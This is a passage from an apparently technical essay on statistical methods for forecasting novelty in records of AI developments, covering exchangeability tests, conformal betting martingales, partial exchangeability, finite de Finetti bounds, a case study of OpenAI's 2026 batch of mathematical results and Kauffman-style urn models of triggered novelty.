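The test measures novelty per observation, not per year. If the share of developments that are of a new kind keeps rising, that counts against every exchangeable model, whatever its prior. A share that doesn't rise is much weaker evidence for exchangeability. Under Kuipers's rule with δ = 2, for example, the expected novelty probability stays at 2/3 after the first observation, yet no exchangeable sequence follows that rule.

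The novelty probability cannot rise on average, but it can rise along a single path. Under the two-parameter rule, the running record has a novelty probability of 0.238. This rises to 0.25 if the next entry is of a new kind and falls to 0.227 if it is of a known kind. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.233. One or two new kinds in a row are therefore no evidence against the model.

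Marking each entry "new" or "old" and testing the marks as if they were coin tosses doesn't work, because the marks depend on position and so are not themselves exchangeable. With the same α and θ, the expected number of new kinds is about 5.4 in the first ten entries and 2.9 in the next ten. A coin-toss test would tend to flag this normal decline as a change in the process, and it could miss a real rise that cancelled the decline.

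### A permutation test for late singletons

A better test shuffles the observations themselves. As Zabell notes, every exchangeable model makes all orderings equally likely, given how often each kind appears. The running record has about 3.9 trillion orderings, and the forecaster can calculate the probability of a pattern among them without choosing a prior or values for α and θ.

Suppose that all four singletons fall in the last five places. Only five of the 4,845 ways to choose four places out of 20 lie entirely within the last five, so the probability of this under exchangeability is 5/4845, or about 0.001. Four of the first 15 entries were new when they arrived, compared with four of the last five, but the Good–Turing estimate is still 0.20.

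Counting new kinds instead of singletons gives the same answer if the forecaster shuffles the observations before marking which are new. A shuffled record has about one new entry in its last five places on average, and it has four only if all the singletons land there. Shuffling the "new" and "old" marks instead would give a probability of 0.058 for four or more new entries in the last five places. That is far too high, because this method doesn't account for how rare late novelty is under exchangeability.

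The result of 0.001 assumes that the forecaster decided to look at the last five places before seeing the data. Someone who would have been just as impressed by four singletons in any five consecutive places has to count 65 possible sets of positions instead of 5, which raises the probability to 0.013. Extending the window back from the present until it contains every singleton doesn't change the probability, because "all four are in the last five places" means the same as "the earliest is in place 16 or later". A forecaster who tries 50 unrelated patterns, each with a probability of 0.001, has up to a 5% chance of finding at least one by luck.

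A short record also makes moderate changes hard to detect. Suppose the forecaster decides in advance to compare the two halves of the running record at the 5% level. By chance alone, all four singletons fall in the second half with probability 0.043, and at least three do with probability 0.29, so only four out of four would be significant. Suppose also that the process has changed, and each singleton is three times as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. If we treat the singletons as independent, the forecaster detects the change only 32% of the time. In a record of 100 entries with 20 singletons, 14 in the second half would be enough, and the forecaster would detect the same change about 79% of the time.

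Even a clear rejection of exchangeability doesn't identify the cause. Researchers may have become more inventive, or whoever keeps the record may have started sorting developments into finer categories, which makes recent ones look more distinctive than older ones. Delays can have the same effect. If a new line of research takes a year to attract followers, the latest kinds will usually be singletons, even if new kinds arrive at a steady rate.

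### Betting against exchangeability

Records of AI developments keep growing, and a forecaster who repeats an ordinary test after every entry will eventually raise too many false alarms. *Betting on Moments* (Szabadváry, 2026) describes an alternative in which an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability, at odds that are fair if exchangeability holds. If it does hold, the capital is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next bet equals its present value. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches C to 1/C. A forecaster who raises the alarm only when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false one, however often they check.

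Under any exchangeable model, the expected value of the novelty probability never rises, so Ville's inequality also applies to it. The chance that it will ever double from its present value is at most one half.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proved that betting on each observation in turn can't test exchangeability. Suppose a bet multiplies the gambler's capital by a if the next development is in translation and by b if it isn't. Exchangeable models include one for every possible long-run share p of translation, and the bet must not favour the gambler under any of them. So pa + (1 − p)b can't exceed 1 for any p. Setting p to 1 shows that a can't exceed 1, and setting p to 0 shows the same for b, so the gambler's capital can never grow, whatever the order of the record.

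Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews a way round this problem, the conformal test martingale, in which the gambler sees less of the data. The forecaster chooses a rule that scores how strange each entry looks beside all the others so far, and the gambler bets only on how the newest entry ranks. Under every exchangeable model, the newest entry is equally likely to take any rank, so the gambler knows the fair odds without knowing which model is right. The forecaster turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value:

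**p = (entries with a higher score + U × entries with the same score)/n**

Here U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the newest entry counts among those with the same score. If the record is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Any scoring rule is valid if it ignores the order of the entries. Vovk scored each image in a well-known collection of handwritten digits by comparing its distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of a different digit. A one-off test on these scores gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A forecaster could similarly score AI developments by the distance between their descriptions.

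A simple rule for novelty gives singletons a score of 1 and all other entries 0. Whenever a new kind appears, its p-value is a random number between 0 and the Good–Turing estimate for the record so far. A run of low p-values means that new kinds are arriving more often than estimated.

Suppose the singletons in the late-singleton ordering are in places 16, 17, 19 and 20. A standard betting method, the Simple Jumper, multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(p − 1/2) at each step. It divides the capital among five values of ε between −1 and 1, and regularly moves some of it between them so that the gambler can respond to a change. An unusually lucky gambler might bet nothing on the first 15 entries and then put everything on ε = −1, the best of the five values for low p-values. Even then, the final capital averages only about 4.0 over the random tie-breaks. With ε = −2, the steepest straight-line bet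 possible, it averages about 11. Neither average reaches the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level, although the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.001 for an ordering of this type. The betting method loses power in exchange for allowing a check after every entry.

Recent work has lowered the threshold for an alarm somewhat. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) calibrates the threshold instead of relying on Ville's general bound, which is possible because the capital behaves identically under every exchangeable model. For one conformal test, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives a threshold of about 18.7 instead of 20, or 11.2 if the forecaster commits in advance to stopping after 200 observations. Szabadváry contributes a set of bets that respond to changes in the spread and shape of the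 p-values, whereas the Simple Jumper responds only to changes in their average.

One remaining practical problem is that the scores must come from a source that doesn't change with the record. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) asks how useful the assumption of exchangeability is when the system under test produces its own scores. The same question applies when a forecaster revises the categories as developments arrive.

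The other is that the gambler may not use the raw data to decide when to stop. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated independent tosses of a coin that came up heads 30% of the time, and stopped each run at the first five tails in a row. The capital from a conformal test averaged 1.39 over 10,000 runs, although a valid test would have kept the average at or below 1. Anyone who follows AI news will find this rule hard to obey, because a run of surprises would prompt them to check the test. Choe and Ramdas restore validity with a formula that sharply reduces the highest capital reached so far. With a formula that Ramdas and colleagues suggest, a peak of 100 counts as only 3.2, and the capital would have to reach about 1,560 to count as 20.

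### Playing many games at once

Ramdas and colleagues avoid the restriction on stopping by having the gambler play a separate game against every model in which the observations are independent. Only the lowest capital across all the games counts as evidence. The result is an *e-process*, a quantity whose expected value under exchangeability is at most 1 whenever the forecaster stops, even if they have looked at all the data. For a record with two categories, their version is a ratio:

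**(average probability of the record over all Markov models)/(highest probability under any independent model)**

In these Markov models, each observation depends on the one before it. The average uses a standard prior over the models.

Suppose the forecaster decided in advance to track translation, which turns out to be the largest kind in the running record, and its six entries all come at the end. The average in the numerator is about 0.00068. The best independent model gives translation a share of 0.3 and the whole record a probability of about 0.0000049. The e-process is about 138, enough for an alarm at the 1% level. So even 20 entries can produce an alarm if the pattern is extreme and the forecaster tracks a single category.

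The method is much less suited to new kinds. With two categories, averaging over the Markov models reduces the measured evidence by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to n. With eight categories, the bound on that factor grows like n²⁸, which would overwhelm any evidence in a short record. The forecaster also has to list the categories beforehand, and the marks "new" and "old" can't replace them because those marks aren't exchangeable.

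Ramdas and colleagues tried their e-process on 4,404 days of London weather, 59% of them rainy, and found overwhelming evidence that the order of wet and dry days mattered. They also simulated 5,000 tosses of a coin with a 10% chance of heads, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. The e-process detected this change easily, although they had designed it to detect Markov dependence. Choe and Ramdas later called it powerless against change points, which seems too strong given this simulation. But the evidence does fade if the second regime lasts long enough, because the early tosses matter less and less.

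*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) introduces a third kind of game, which works for any type of observation. The gambler sees two consecutive entries but not their order, and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, both orders are equally likely, so a correct bet can at most double the capital. The forecaster can stop only after a complete pair.

The method detects dependence between neighbouring entries well, but it can miss a change that affects neighbours equally. In the late-singleton ordering, places 15 and 16 hold a known kind followed by a new one, and places 17 and 18 hold a new kind followed by a known one. A gambler who bet equally on "new comes second" in both pairs would win one bet and lose the other. Places 19 and 20 both hold new kinds, so their order gives no information about novelty. This gambler would therefore make no profit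 from the rise that gave 0.001 in the permutation test.

No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss has a different chance of heads from the later ones. The sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss can never provide enough evidence to show it.

### The game of red or blue

For de Finetti, exchangeability is a judgement that a forecaster makes about a record, so strictly speaking no test could show that it is false. But a forecaster who gives exchangeable models all of the probability will always predict from the counts alone, whatever the order of the observations. Even after seeing the late-singleton pattern, which they would have given a probability of 0.001 in advance, they would not change their estimate.

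The philosopher Donald Gillies (2001) argues in *Bayesianism and the Fixity of the Theoretical Framework* that assuming exchangeability tacitly assumes independence. By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster who judges an infinite sequence exchangeable must treat it as independent draws with unknown shares. Gillies thinks this is reasonable only if the draws really are independent, which needs to be tested. The link is weaker for finite records. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable but not independent.

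Gillies illustrates the danger with the game of red or blue. A score starts at 0, and a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds one to the score and tails subtracts one. The result of each turn is blue if the new score is 0 or more, and red if it is negative. An observer sees only the colours.

The colours are not independent, although the tosses are. After three turns, blue–blue–red and red–blue–blue each have probability 1/8, but blue–red–blue is impossible, because a first blue puts the score at 1 and a single toss cannot make it negative. Long runs are common, and the share of blue never settles to a fixed value.

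An observer who assumes exchangeability can predict very badly. Suppose the first 900 turns are blue and the next 99 are red. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 901/1001, or 0.90, that the next turn will be blue. But the first red turn must have put the score at −1, and the score has stayed negative for the 98 turns since. Someone who knew the rules would calculate a 1/100 chance of blue on the next turn.

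A Bayesian can reply that an observer who knows nothing about the game should not be certain of exchangeability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks any rational forecaster should divide their belief among several possibilities, including a process with stable chances, a deterministic pattern and a Markov process. Even a small initial probability for models in which order matters would grow quickly in the red-or-blue example.

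The observer doesn't need to think of the right model, either. The colours don't follow a simple Markov process, because the chance of a change depends on the hidden score and not just on the last colour. But after red had followed red 98 times out of 98, a Markov model with the same standard prior as in the e-process would give blue a probability of 0.5/99, or about 0.005. This is much closer to the true 0.01 than 0.90 is. Gillies's example is therefore a strong argument against holding exchangeability without reservation, but a weaker one against using it as a working assumption.

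Schwarz acknowledges that this reply has a drawback, because a mixture of such different models is not exchangeable and has none of the usual weaker symmetries. De Finetti's theorem no longer applies to the forecaster's beliefs as a whole, so the forecaster has to decide directly which kinds of order to take seriously and how much probability to give them.

These choices matter a great deal in a short record. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% of the initial probability to exchangeable models and 1% to a rival in which all four singletons of the running record must fall in the last five places. The late-singleton pattern is 969 times as probable under the rival as under the exchangeable models, so the rival's probability rises from 1% to 91%. If under the rival the next entry also has a 0.8 chance of being new, in line with the last five entries, the overall probability that the next entry is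 new rises from 0.20 to 0.74. A more cautious forecaster might divide the same 1% equally among 20 rivals, each predicting a different pattern. The rival that fits then reaches only 33%, and the probability that the next entry is new is 0.40.

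## Grouping developments by field, laboratory or period

A forecaster who rejects exchangeability for a whole record may still accept it among entries grouped by field, laboratory or period. For example, the order of one laboratory's developments may carry no information, even if it matters which laboratory produced them. De Finetti proposed this weaker judgement, called partial exchangeability, in a 1938 paper translated into English as *On the condition of partial exchangeability*.

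### A joint prior for several groups

Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, explains the idea with a yes-or-no outcome for n₁ men and n₂ women. Suppose that shuffling the outcomes among the men, or among the women, would not change the forecaster's probabilities, and that both sequences could continue without end. The probability of any particular set of outcomes must then have the form

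$$P = \int p^{s_1}(1-p)^{n_1-s_1}\; q^{s_2}(1-q)^{n_2-s_2}\; d\mu(p,q)$$

Here s₁ of the men and s₂ of the women have the outcome "yes", p and q are the unknown long-run shares of "yes" among men and women, and μ is a joint prior over p and q. With more groups or more kinds, each group has its own set of shares, and μ is a joint prior over all the sets.

The joint prior controls how much the forecaster learns about one group from the other. If p and q are independent under μ, the forecaster learns nothing about the men from the women's outcomes. If μ allows only p = q, the forecaster pools the two groups completely, as under ordinary exchangeability. For cases in between, de Finetti suggested a prior with density proportional to e^(−λ(p−q)²), which holds the two shares closer together as λ grows.

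Suppose laboratories A and B each produced ten entries in the running record, and A produced five of the six translation entries. Flat priors at the two extremes give the following forecasts for each laboratory's next development.

| Joint prior | A's next is in translation | B's next is in translation |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| De Finetti's prior, λ = 20 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Full pooling | 0.32 | 0.32 |

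Choosing λ = 20 means expecting the two shares to differ by about 0.15. λ is hard to estimate from this record because it describes how much laboratories differ from one another, and two laboratories provide only one comparison. A forecaster with data from twenty laboratories could estimate it much better, even if each had only a few entries.

### Choosing the groups

Grouping can explain a pattern that would otherwise count against exchangeability. In the late-singleton ordering, all four singletons of the running record fall in the last five places, which has a probability of about 0.001 if the whole record is exchangeable. Suppose laboratory B produced all of those last five entries. The forecaster should then shuffle each laboratory's entries separately. The four singletons land among B's last five entries in 5 of 210 cases, a probability of 0.024. Much of the apparent rise in novelty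 came from B's larger share of recent entries, although 0.024 is still low enough to suggest that B itself was changing.

The forecaster must not choose the groups by searching for the split that makes the pattern disappear. Smaller groups always make symmetry easier to accept but less useful. Leonetti (2016), in *Finite partially exchangeable laws are signed mixtures of product laws*, points out that if every observation has its own group, any set of probabilities satisfies the symmetry condition. Assuming the condition then gives the forecaster no basis for prediction.

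Periods are the hardest groups to use for forecasting. A laboratory that has produced ten developments will probably produce more, so its history is relevant. But a forecast for next year may concern a period with no entries, and the forecast then depends entirely on how the joint prior connects that period to earlier ones. Knowing exactly where each period begins and ends does not remove this dependence.

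Partial exchangeability also doesn't specify how likely each group is to produce the next development. If A and B are equally likely to produce it, the middle row of the table gives a 0.31 chance that it is in translation. If B produces four of every five developments, the chance is 0.27.

Many records carry more than one label per entry, so the number of groups grows quickly. Five laboratories and six fields make 30 combinations, more than there are entries in the running record. Diaconis describes a further symmetry, in which two entries swap fields but keep their laboratories. For example, an entry from A in translation and one from B in chip design would become one from A in chip design and one from B in translation. If such swaps never change the probability of an exchangeable record, each combination's share is its laboratory's share multiplied by its field's share. The forecaster then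 has to learn nine free numbers instead of 29. However, the symmetry would be a poor assumption for AI as a whole, because many laboratories specialise.

### Kinds that several groups share

When developments are grouped by laboratory, a development may be of a kind that is new to its laboratory but already seen elsewhere, or new to the whole record. A species-sampling model for several groups has to let the groups share kinds, including kinds that nobody has seen yet.

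The hierarchical Pitman–Yor model does this by using the two-parameter rule at two levels. Each laboratory has its own urn, and all the laboratories have access to one shared urn. Most of the time a laboratory repeats a kind from its own urn. When it draws the black ball, it takes a kind from the shared urn instead, where other laboratories may already have found it. Only if the draw from the shared urn is also black is the kind new to the record. The chance that laboratory j's next development is of a kind new to the record is therefore

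$$\frac{\theta + \alpha k_j}{n_j + \theta} \times \frac{\theta_0 + \alpha_0 k}{m + \theta_0}$$

Here nⱼ is the number of entries from laboratory j, kⱼ is the number of times it has drawn from the shared urn, m is the total number of such draws across laboratories, and k is the number of kinds in the whole record. The parameters θ and α belong to the laboratories' urns, and θ₀ and α₀ to the shared one.

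Suppose A's ten entries fall into three kinds, with counts 5, 4 and 1, and B's into seven, with counts 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Two kinds appear in both laboratories, so the record still has 8 kinds. If each laboratory drew each of its kinds from the shared urn once, A made three draws and B made seven. With α = α₀ = 0.5, θ = 1 and θ₀ = 5, the expected number of kinds in such a record is about 8, and the model gives the following estimates.

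| Laboratory | Method | New to the laboratory | New to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good–Turing | 0.10 | 0 |
| A | Hierarchical | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| B | Good–Turing | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | Hierarchical | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The Good–Turing figures in the last column are the proportion of each laboratory's entries that are singletons in the whole record. They average 0.20, the same as the estimate without groups. But an estimate of zero for A is hard to believe after only ten entries, and the hierarchical model avoids it by using data from B. A laboratory could also have drawn the same kind from the shared urn several times. The full calculation averages over these possibilities, which changes the figures only slightly here.

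This model has counterparts to the two extremes of pooling. As θ grows, the laboratories draw nearly every development from the shared urn, and their differences vanish. As θ₀ grows, the shared urn almost always supplies a new kind, so in the limit no two laboratories share a kind. The running record rules out this second extreme because both laboratories have worked on translation.

The estimate of 0.25 for B may be too low, because the model uses the same α and θ for both laboratories and so attributes part of B's greater variety to chance. The forecaster could give each laboratory its own parameters, but ten entries are far too few to estimate them.

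### Markov chains and abandoned approaches

A forecaster can also group each entry by the kind that came just before it. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) call a sequence partially exchangeable if its probability depends only on its first observation and its transition counts (how often each kind follows each other kind).

With game playing (G) and translation (T), the sequences GGTTG and GTTGG both start with G and contain one transition each from G to G, G to T, T to T and T to G, so they must be equally probable. GTGTG also has three Gs and two Ts, so ordinary exchangeability would give it the same probability as the other two. But it switches field at every step, so here its probability can differ. If the chances of a switch from G and from T have independent flat priors, then, given a first G, GTGTG has probability 1/9 and the other two have 1/36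 each.

Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process, one that is certain to return to its starting point again and again, has this symmetry if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. The mixture represents uncertainty about the chances of moving from one kind to another.

AI research may not be recurrent. A field might use hand-written rules (R) for some time and then switch permanently to neural networks (N), as in RRRRNNNN. No other sequence has the same start and the same transition counts, so the symmetry condition holds trivially and does not constrain when the switch comes. A forecaster could be certain that the switch comes after exactly ten entries and still satisfy the condition.

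A forecaster who thinks that an approach R becomes more likely to be replaced each year needs a model other than a mixture of Markov chains. Each chain in the mixture has a constant probability of leaving R, and the longer R lasts, the more likely the forecaster thinks it is that this probability is small. The forecaster's probability of a switch at the next step can therefore only stay level or fall as R ages.

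It is difficult to tell from a record whether an approach has been abandoned permanently. Recurrence is a claim about an endless future, so a finite record can neither establish nor refute it. Neural networks, for example, fell out of favour more than once before they came to dominate the field, and someone writing during one of those periods could easily have called them abandoned.

A Markov model also needs a lot of data. For the 8 kinds in the running record, it has 56 free transition probabilities to estimate from only 19 transitions. It also cannot predict what follows a kind that has just appeared for the first time, unless the forecaster adds a prior based on other kinds.

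### A symmetry as a choice of summary

Diaconis describes a more general idea, developed with Freedman, that covers all of these cases. The forecaster chooses a summary of the record and judges that any two sequences with the same summary are equally probable. If the summaries for records of different lengths fit together in a simple way, a version of de Finetti's theorem follows.

| Judgement | What two records must share to be equally probable |
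|---|---|
| Exchangeability | The count of each kind |
| Partition exchangeability | The number of kinds seen once, twice and so on |
| Exchangeability within groups | The count of each kind in each group |
| Markov symmetry | The first observation and the transition counts |

Choosing a symmetry therefore means deciding which facts about the record matter. Statisticians call a summary of those facts sufficient, because nothing else in the record would improve the forecast.

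A summary can be too detailed or too coarse. If it is the entire record, no two records share it, and the symmetry places no constraint on the probabilities. If it is only the length of the record, all sequences of G and T of the same length are equally probable. Each observation is then like the toss of a fair coin, and even after a thousand translation advances in a row, the probability that the next advance is in translation would still be 1/2. The forecaster learns from experience only with a summary between these extremes.

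Diaconis finds direct symmetries more natural to reason about than summaries, and his preference seems right for AI records. A forecaster can readily judge whether swapping two of a laboratory's developments would matter, but would find it much harder to judge whether two long histories with the same table of transitions are equally credible.

### Short regimes

De Finetti's theorem and its extensions apply to sequences that could continue forever, but a regime in AI research may last for only a few dozen developments. A finite sequence can be exchangeable without being a mixture of independent draws.

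*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives an example with two observations. In an AI version, laboratories A and B will each release one model this year, and either is equally likely to be first. The orders AB and BA each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable, and AA and BB are impossible. If the two releases were instead independent draws with a fixed share for each laboratory, AA or BB would be possible whatever the shares. Averaging over different shares cannot remove that possibility, so this exchangeable pair is not a mixture of independent draws.

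Leonetti proved that finite exchangeable sequences, with or without groups, can always be represented in de Finetti's form if the weights may be negative. In this example, a fair coin gets a weight of 2, while a coin that always gives A and a coin that always gives B get −1/2 each. These weights produce the correct probabilities, but a negative weight can't be interpreted as a degree of belief.

The failure becomes small when the forecaster considers only a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman measured it in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). For k observations out of an exchangeable n, the distance to the nearest mixture of independent draws is at most

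**2ck/n** with c types of observation, or **k(k − 1)/n** with any number of types.

The distance here is twice the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any single event, so it can't exceed 2. Gavalakis and colleagues use this definition, but they print the second bound as k(k − 1)/2n in one place and k(k − 1)/n in another. Only the larger version fits this definition. For example, the distance between drawing five balls with replacement and without replacement from 30 different balls is about 0.59, which is more than the smaller version allows.

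For a regime of 30 developments, the bound for any number of types is 0.2 when k = 3 and 0.67 when k = 5. The largest possible error in the probability of an event is half the bound, or 0.10 for three developments and 0.33 for five. For all 20 entries of the running record, the bound is 12.7, far above the maximum of 2, so it guarantees nothing. The regime would have to contain 1,900 developments to bring this bound down to 0.2.

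These worst cases occur when each observation can happen only once, as when drawing balls without replacement. A list of open problems is close to this situation because a solved problem leaves the list. By contrast, Leonetti shows that in a mixture of independent draws, seeing a kind never makes it less likely to come next in the same group. A forecaster who believes that each success uses up an opportunity therefore cannot use such a mixture, even if the order of successes carries no information.

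The Good–Turing estimate is easier to justify than the mixture when a regime is short. It requires only that n + 1 observations be exchangeable, the n already recorded and the next one, so it remains valid even if the regime ends soon afterwards. The forecaster still has to believe that the next observation belongs to the same regime.

### OpenAI's batch of mathematical results

A set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is unusually close to an exchangeable group. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave about 4,000 mathematics problems to one unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription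 service.

Exchangeability within this batch is defensible because each problem got much the same treatment. If the model worked on each problem separately, solving one did not make it better at the next, and a problem's position on the list carried no information. The problems differ greatly in difficulty, but a forecaster who can't tell which are hard can still treat them as exchangeable. A forecaster who can tell should group them by field or difficulty.

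The batch also includes the failures, which most lists of AI achievements leave out. The model produced solutions or progress on 9.3% of the problems, and Laplace's rule gives the same probability for one more problem from the same source. With 4,000 trials, the standard deviation of this estimate is about half a percentage point. If we treat the outcomes of 20 problems picked at random from the batch as independent draws, the finite theorem limits the error in the probability of any event to 0.01.

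The figure depends on what counts as success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions count, the success rate falls to about 5.9%. OpenAI had also withdrawn three of the proofs by the time they wrote the paper.

Some results don't fit the symmetry. Constantin notes that OpenAI obtained two of them, a zero-free region for the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, outside its standard procedure, so a careful forecaster would leave these out or group them separately. Other results depend on one another. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a rational solution uses two other new results from the batch. If the model could use those results only after proving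 them, the order of the problems mattered.

To estimate a novelty probability from the batch, the forecaster would have to sort the 372 results into kinds, perhaps by their main method of proof. If 30 of those kinds contained only one result each, the Good–Turing estimate would be 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The estimate would apply to the next problem the same model solved from the same source.

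The next model is a different matter, because OpenAI's models were changing quickly in 2026. In August the company published an earlier model's solutions to ten problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that humans used that model to prepare the manuscripts. The company began training the October model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

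The August results can't serve as a second group for comparison, because OpenAI selected them. Willison (2026) remarked on 1 August that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Even the rates OpenAI published are not comparable. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. A gap that large can't be chance in a sample of 4,000, so the problems, the procedure or both must have differed.

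A forecaster who treats each model as a group therefore has one group with a known success rate and needs a joint prior to predict the next model's rate. With de Finetti's prior and λ = 20, a rate of 9.3% for the October model implies an expected rate of about 17% for its successor, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Testing the October model on 40,000 problems instead of 4,000 would barely reduce that standard deviation, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about how much the two models differ.

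That prior is also symmetric between the two models, although the forecaster knows which came later. A successor will probably be stronger, which is a reason to expect a higher rate. But if OpenAI gave it only the problems on which the October model had made no progress, those problems are probably harder than average.

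## When one discovery makes others possible

Under an exchangeable model, the discovery of a new kind can make the forecaster expect more new kinds, as it does with the two-parameter rule. This is because the discovery suggests that there are more kinds than the forecaster had thought, just as a naturalist who finds an unfamiliar moth in a wood might infer that the wood is rich in species. In the model, the discovery doesn't change what researchers can find next.

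A discovery can also make others possible. This *feedback* changes the process itself, not just the forecaster's information. The biologist Stuart Kauffman described it using the "adjacent possible", meaning everything one step away from what already exists. Each discovery realizes one of these possibilities and brings new ones within reach. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of video sharing on the internet, which was impossible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second.

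The two effects look alike in a record, because in both cases one new kind makes the next more likely. Telling them apart takes an experiment, such as keeping a discovery secret from all other researchers. Secrecy would lower their chances of finding something new if there were feedback, but not if the discovery were merely informative. Records of AI developments rarely allow such a comparison.

### The urn with triggering

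Tria and colleagues turned Kauffman's idea into a model, the *urn with triggering*. Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Taylor's law in innovation processes*, use a slightly more general version. The urn starts with N₀ balls, all of different colours, and every draw follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, record its colour and put it back.
2. If the colour has come up before, add ρ more balls of that colour.
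3. If the colour is coming up for the first time, add ρ̃ more balls of that colour, plus one ball of each of ν + 1 colours that were not yet in the urn.

The colours in the urn represent what is possible, and the sequence of draws represents what has happened. In the 2013 version, ρ̃ equals ρ, so a colour gets the same reinforcement on its first draw as on later ones.

A first draw uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1 others, a net gain of ν. After n draws that have produced k colours, the chance that the next colour is new is therefore

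$$\frac{N_0 + \nu k}{N_0 + \rho n + a k}, \qquad \text{where } a = \tilde{\rho} + \nu + 1 - \rho$$

The numerator is the number of colours not yet drawn, and the denominator is the total number of balls. The value of a is the number of balls that a first draw of a colour adds to the urn, minus the number that a repeat adds.

In the long run, the number of different colours depends mainly on the relative sizes of ν, which brings in new colours, and ρ, which strengthens old ones.

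| Parameters | Growth in the number of kinds |
|---|---|
| ν = 0 | In proportion to ln n |
| 0 < ν < ρ | In proportion to n^(ν/ρ) |
| ν = ρ | In proportion to n/ln n |
| ν > ρ | In proportion to n |

The second row follows from the formula. If ν is smaller than ρ, k becomes very small relative to n, and the chance of a new kind approaches (ν/ρ) × (k/n). A record that is 1% longer then has about ν/ρ per cent more kinds. If ν/ρ = 0.5, a record ten times as long has about 3.2 times as many kinds.

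If ν is larger than ρ, the share of draws that produce a new kind settles at (ν − ρ)/a. With ρ = ρ̃ = 2 and ν = 3, that share is a quarter, however long the record becomes. An exchangeable model can also produce new kinds at a constant rate, but by Kingman's theorem there must then be a steady supply of kinds that appear only once. In this urn, every colour eventually comes up again. If new lines of work in a field kept appearing at a constant rate and all of them continued, no exchangeable model would fit that field.

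The urn behind the Ewens rule is the exchangeable case with ν = 0. Drawing a colour for the first time then adds only one new colour to the urn, replacing the one that is no longer new. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a scheme in which one novelty does not help bring about another.

### The condition for exchangeability

Three draws are enough to find out when the order matters. Let T be the number of balls in the urn after the first draw. At that point, 1 + ρ̃ of them have the first colour and N₀ + ν have undrawn colours. Consider two patterns, each with one colour that appears twice and one that appears once:

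$$P(\text{first two alike, third new}) = \frac{1+\tilde{\rho}}{T} \times \frac{N_0+\nu}{T+\rho}$$

$$P(\text{second and third alike}) = \frac{N_0+\nu}{T} \times \frac{1+\tilde{\rho}}{T+\tilde{\rho}+\nu+1}$$

The numerators are the same, so the probabilities match only if the last denominators do too. That requires

**ρ̃ + ν + 1 = ρ**

The condition is that a first draw and a repeat must add the same number of balls. Then a = 0, and dividing the top and bottom of the novelty formula by ρ gives (θ + αk)/(n + θ), with α = ν/ρ and θ = N₀/ρ. This is the two-parameter rule, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Aletti and Crimaldi (2021) note in *Damping effect in innovation processes* that sequences from the urn are not exchangeable in general.

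The next table compares two urns that both start with two balls.

| | ρ = 2, ρ̃ = 2, ν = 1 | ρ = 3, ρ̃ = 1, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First two alike, third new | 3/6 × 3/8 = 0.1875 | 2/5 × 3/8 = 0.15 |
| Second and third alike | 3/6 × 3/10 = 0.15 | 3/5 × 2/8 = 0.15 |
| Chance that the third is new, if the second was a repeat | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Chance that the third is new, if the second was new | 0.40 | 0.50 |

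Only the urn on the right is exchangeable, yet it responds more strongly to novelty. Its last two rows show that the chance of another new colour is 0.50 after a new colour, compared with 0.375 after a repeat. In the urn on the left, a new colour is also reinforced so heavily that most of this effect is lost. A tendency for novelty to follow novelty is therefore not evidence against exchangeability.

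The urn on the right also has two equally good explanations. Taken literally, it involves feedback, because drawing a new colour adds two more to the urn. But the same probabilities arise from independent draws with fixed but unknown shares, where nothing changes except the forecaster's information. We couldn't determine which explanation is true from any record of draws, however long. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the next draw, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to fund, delay or conceal a discovery.

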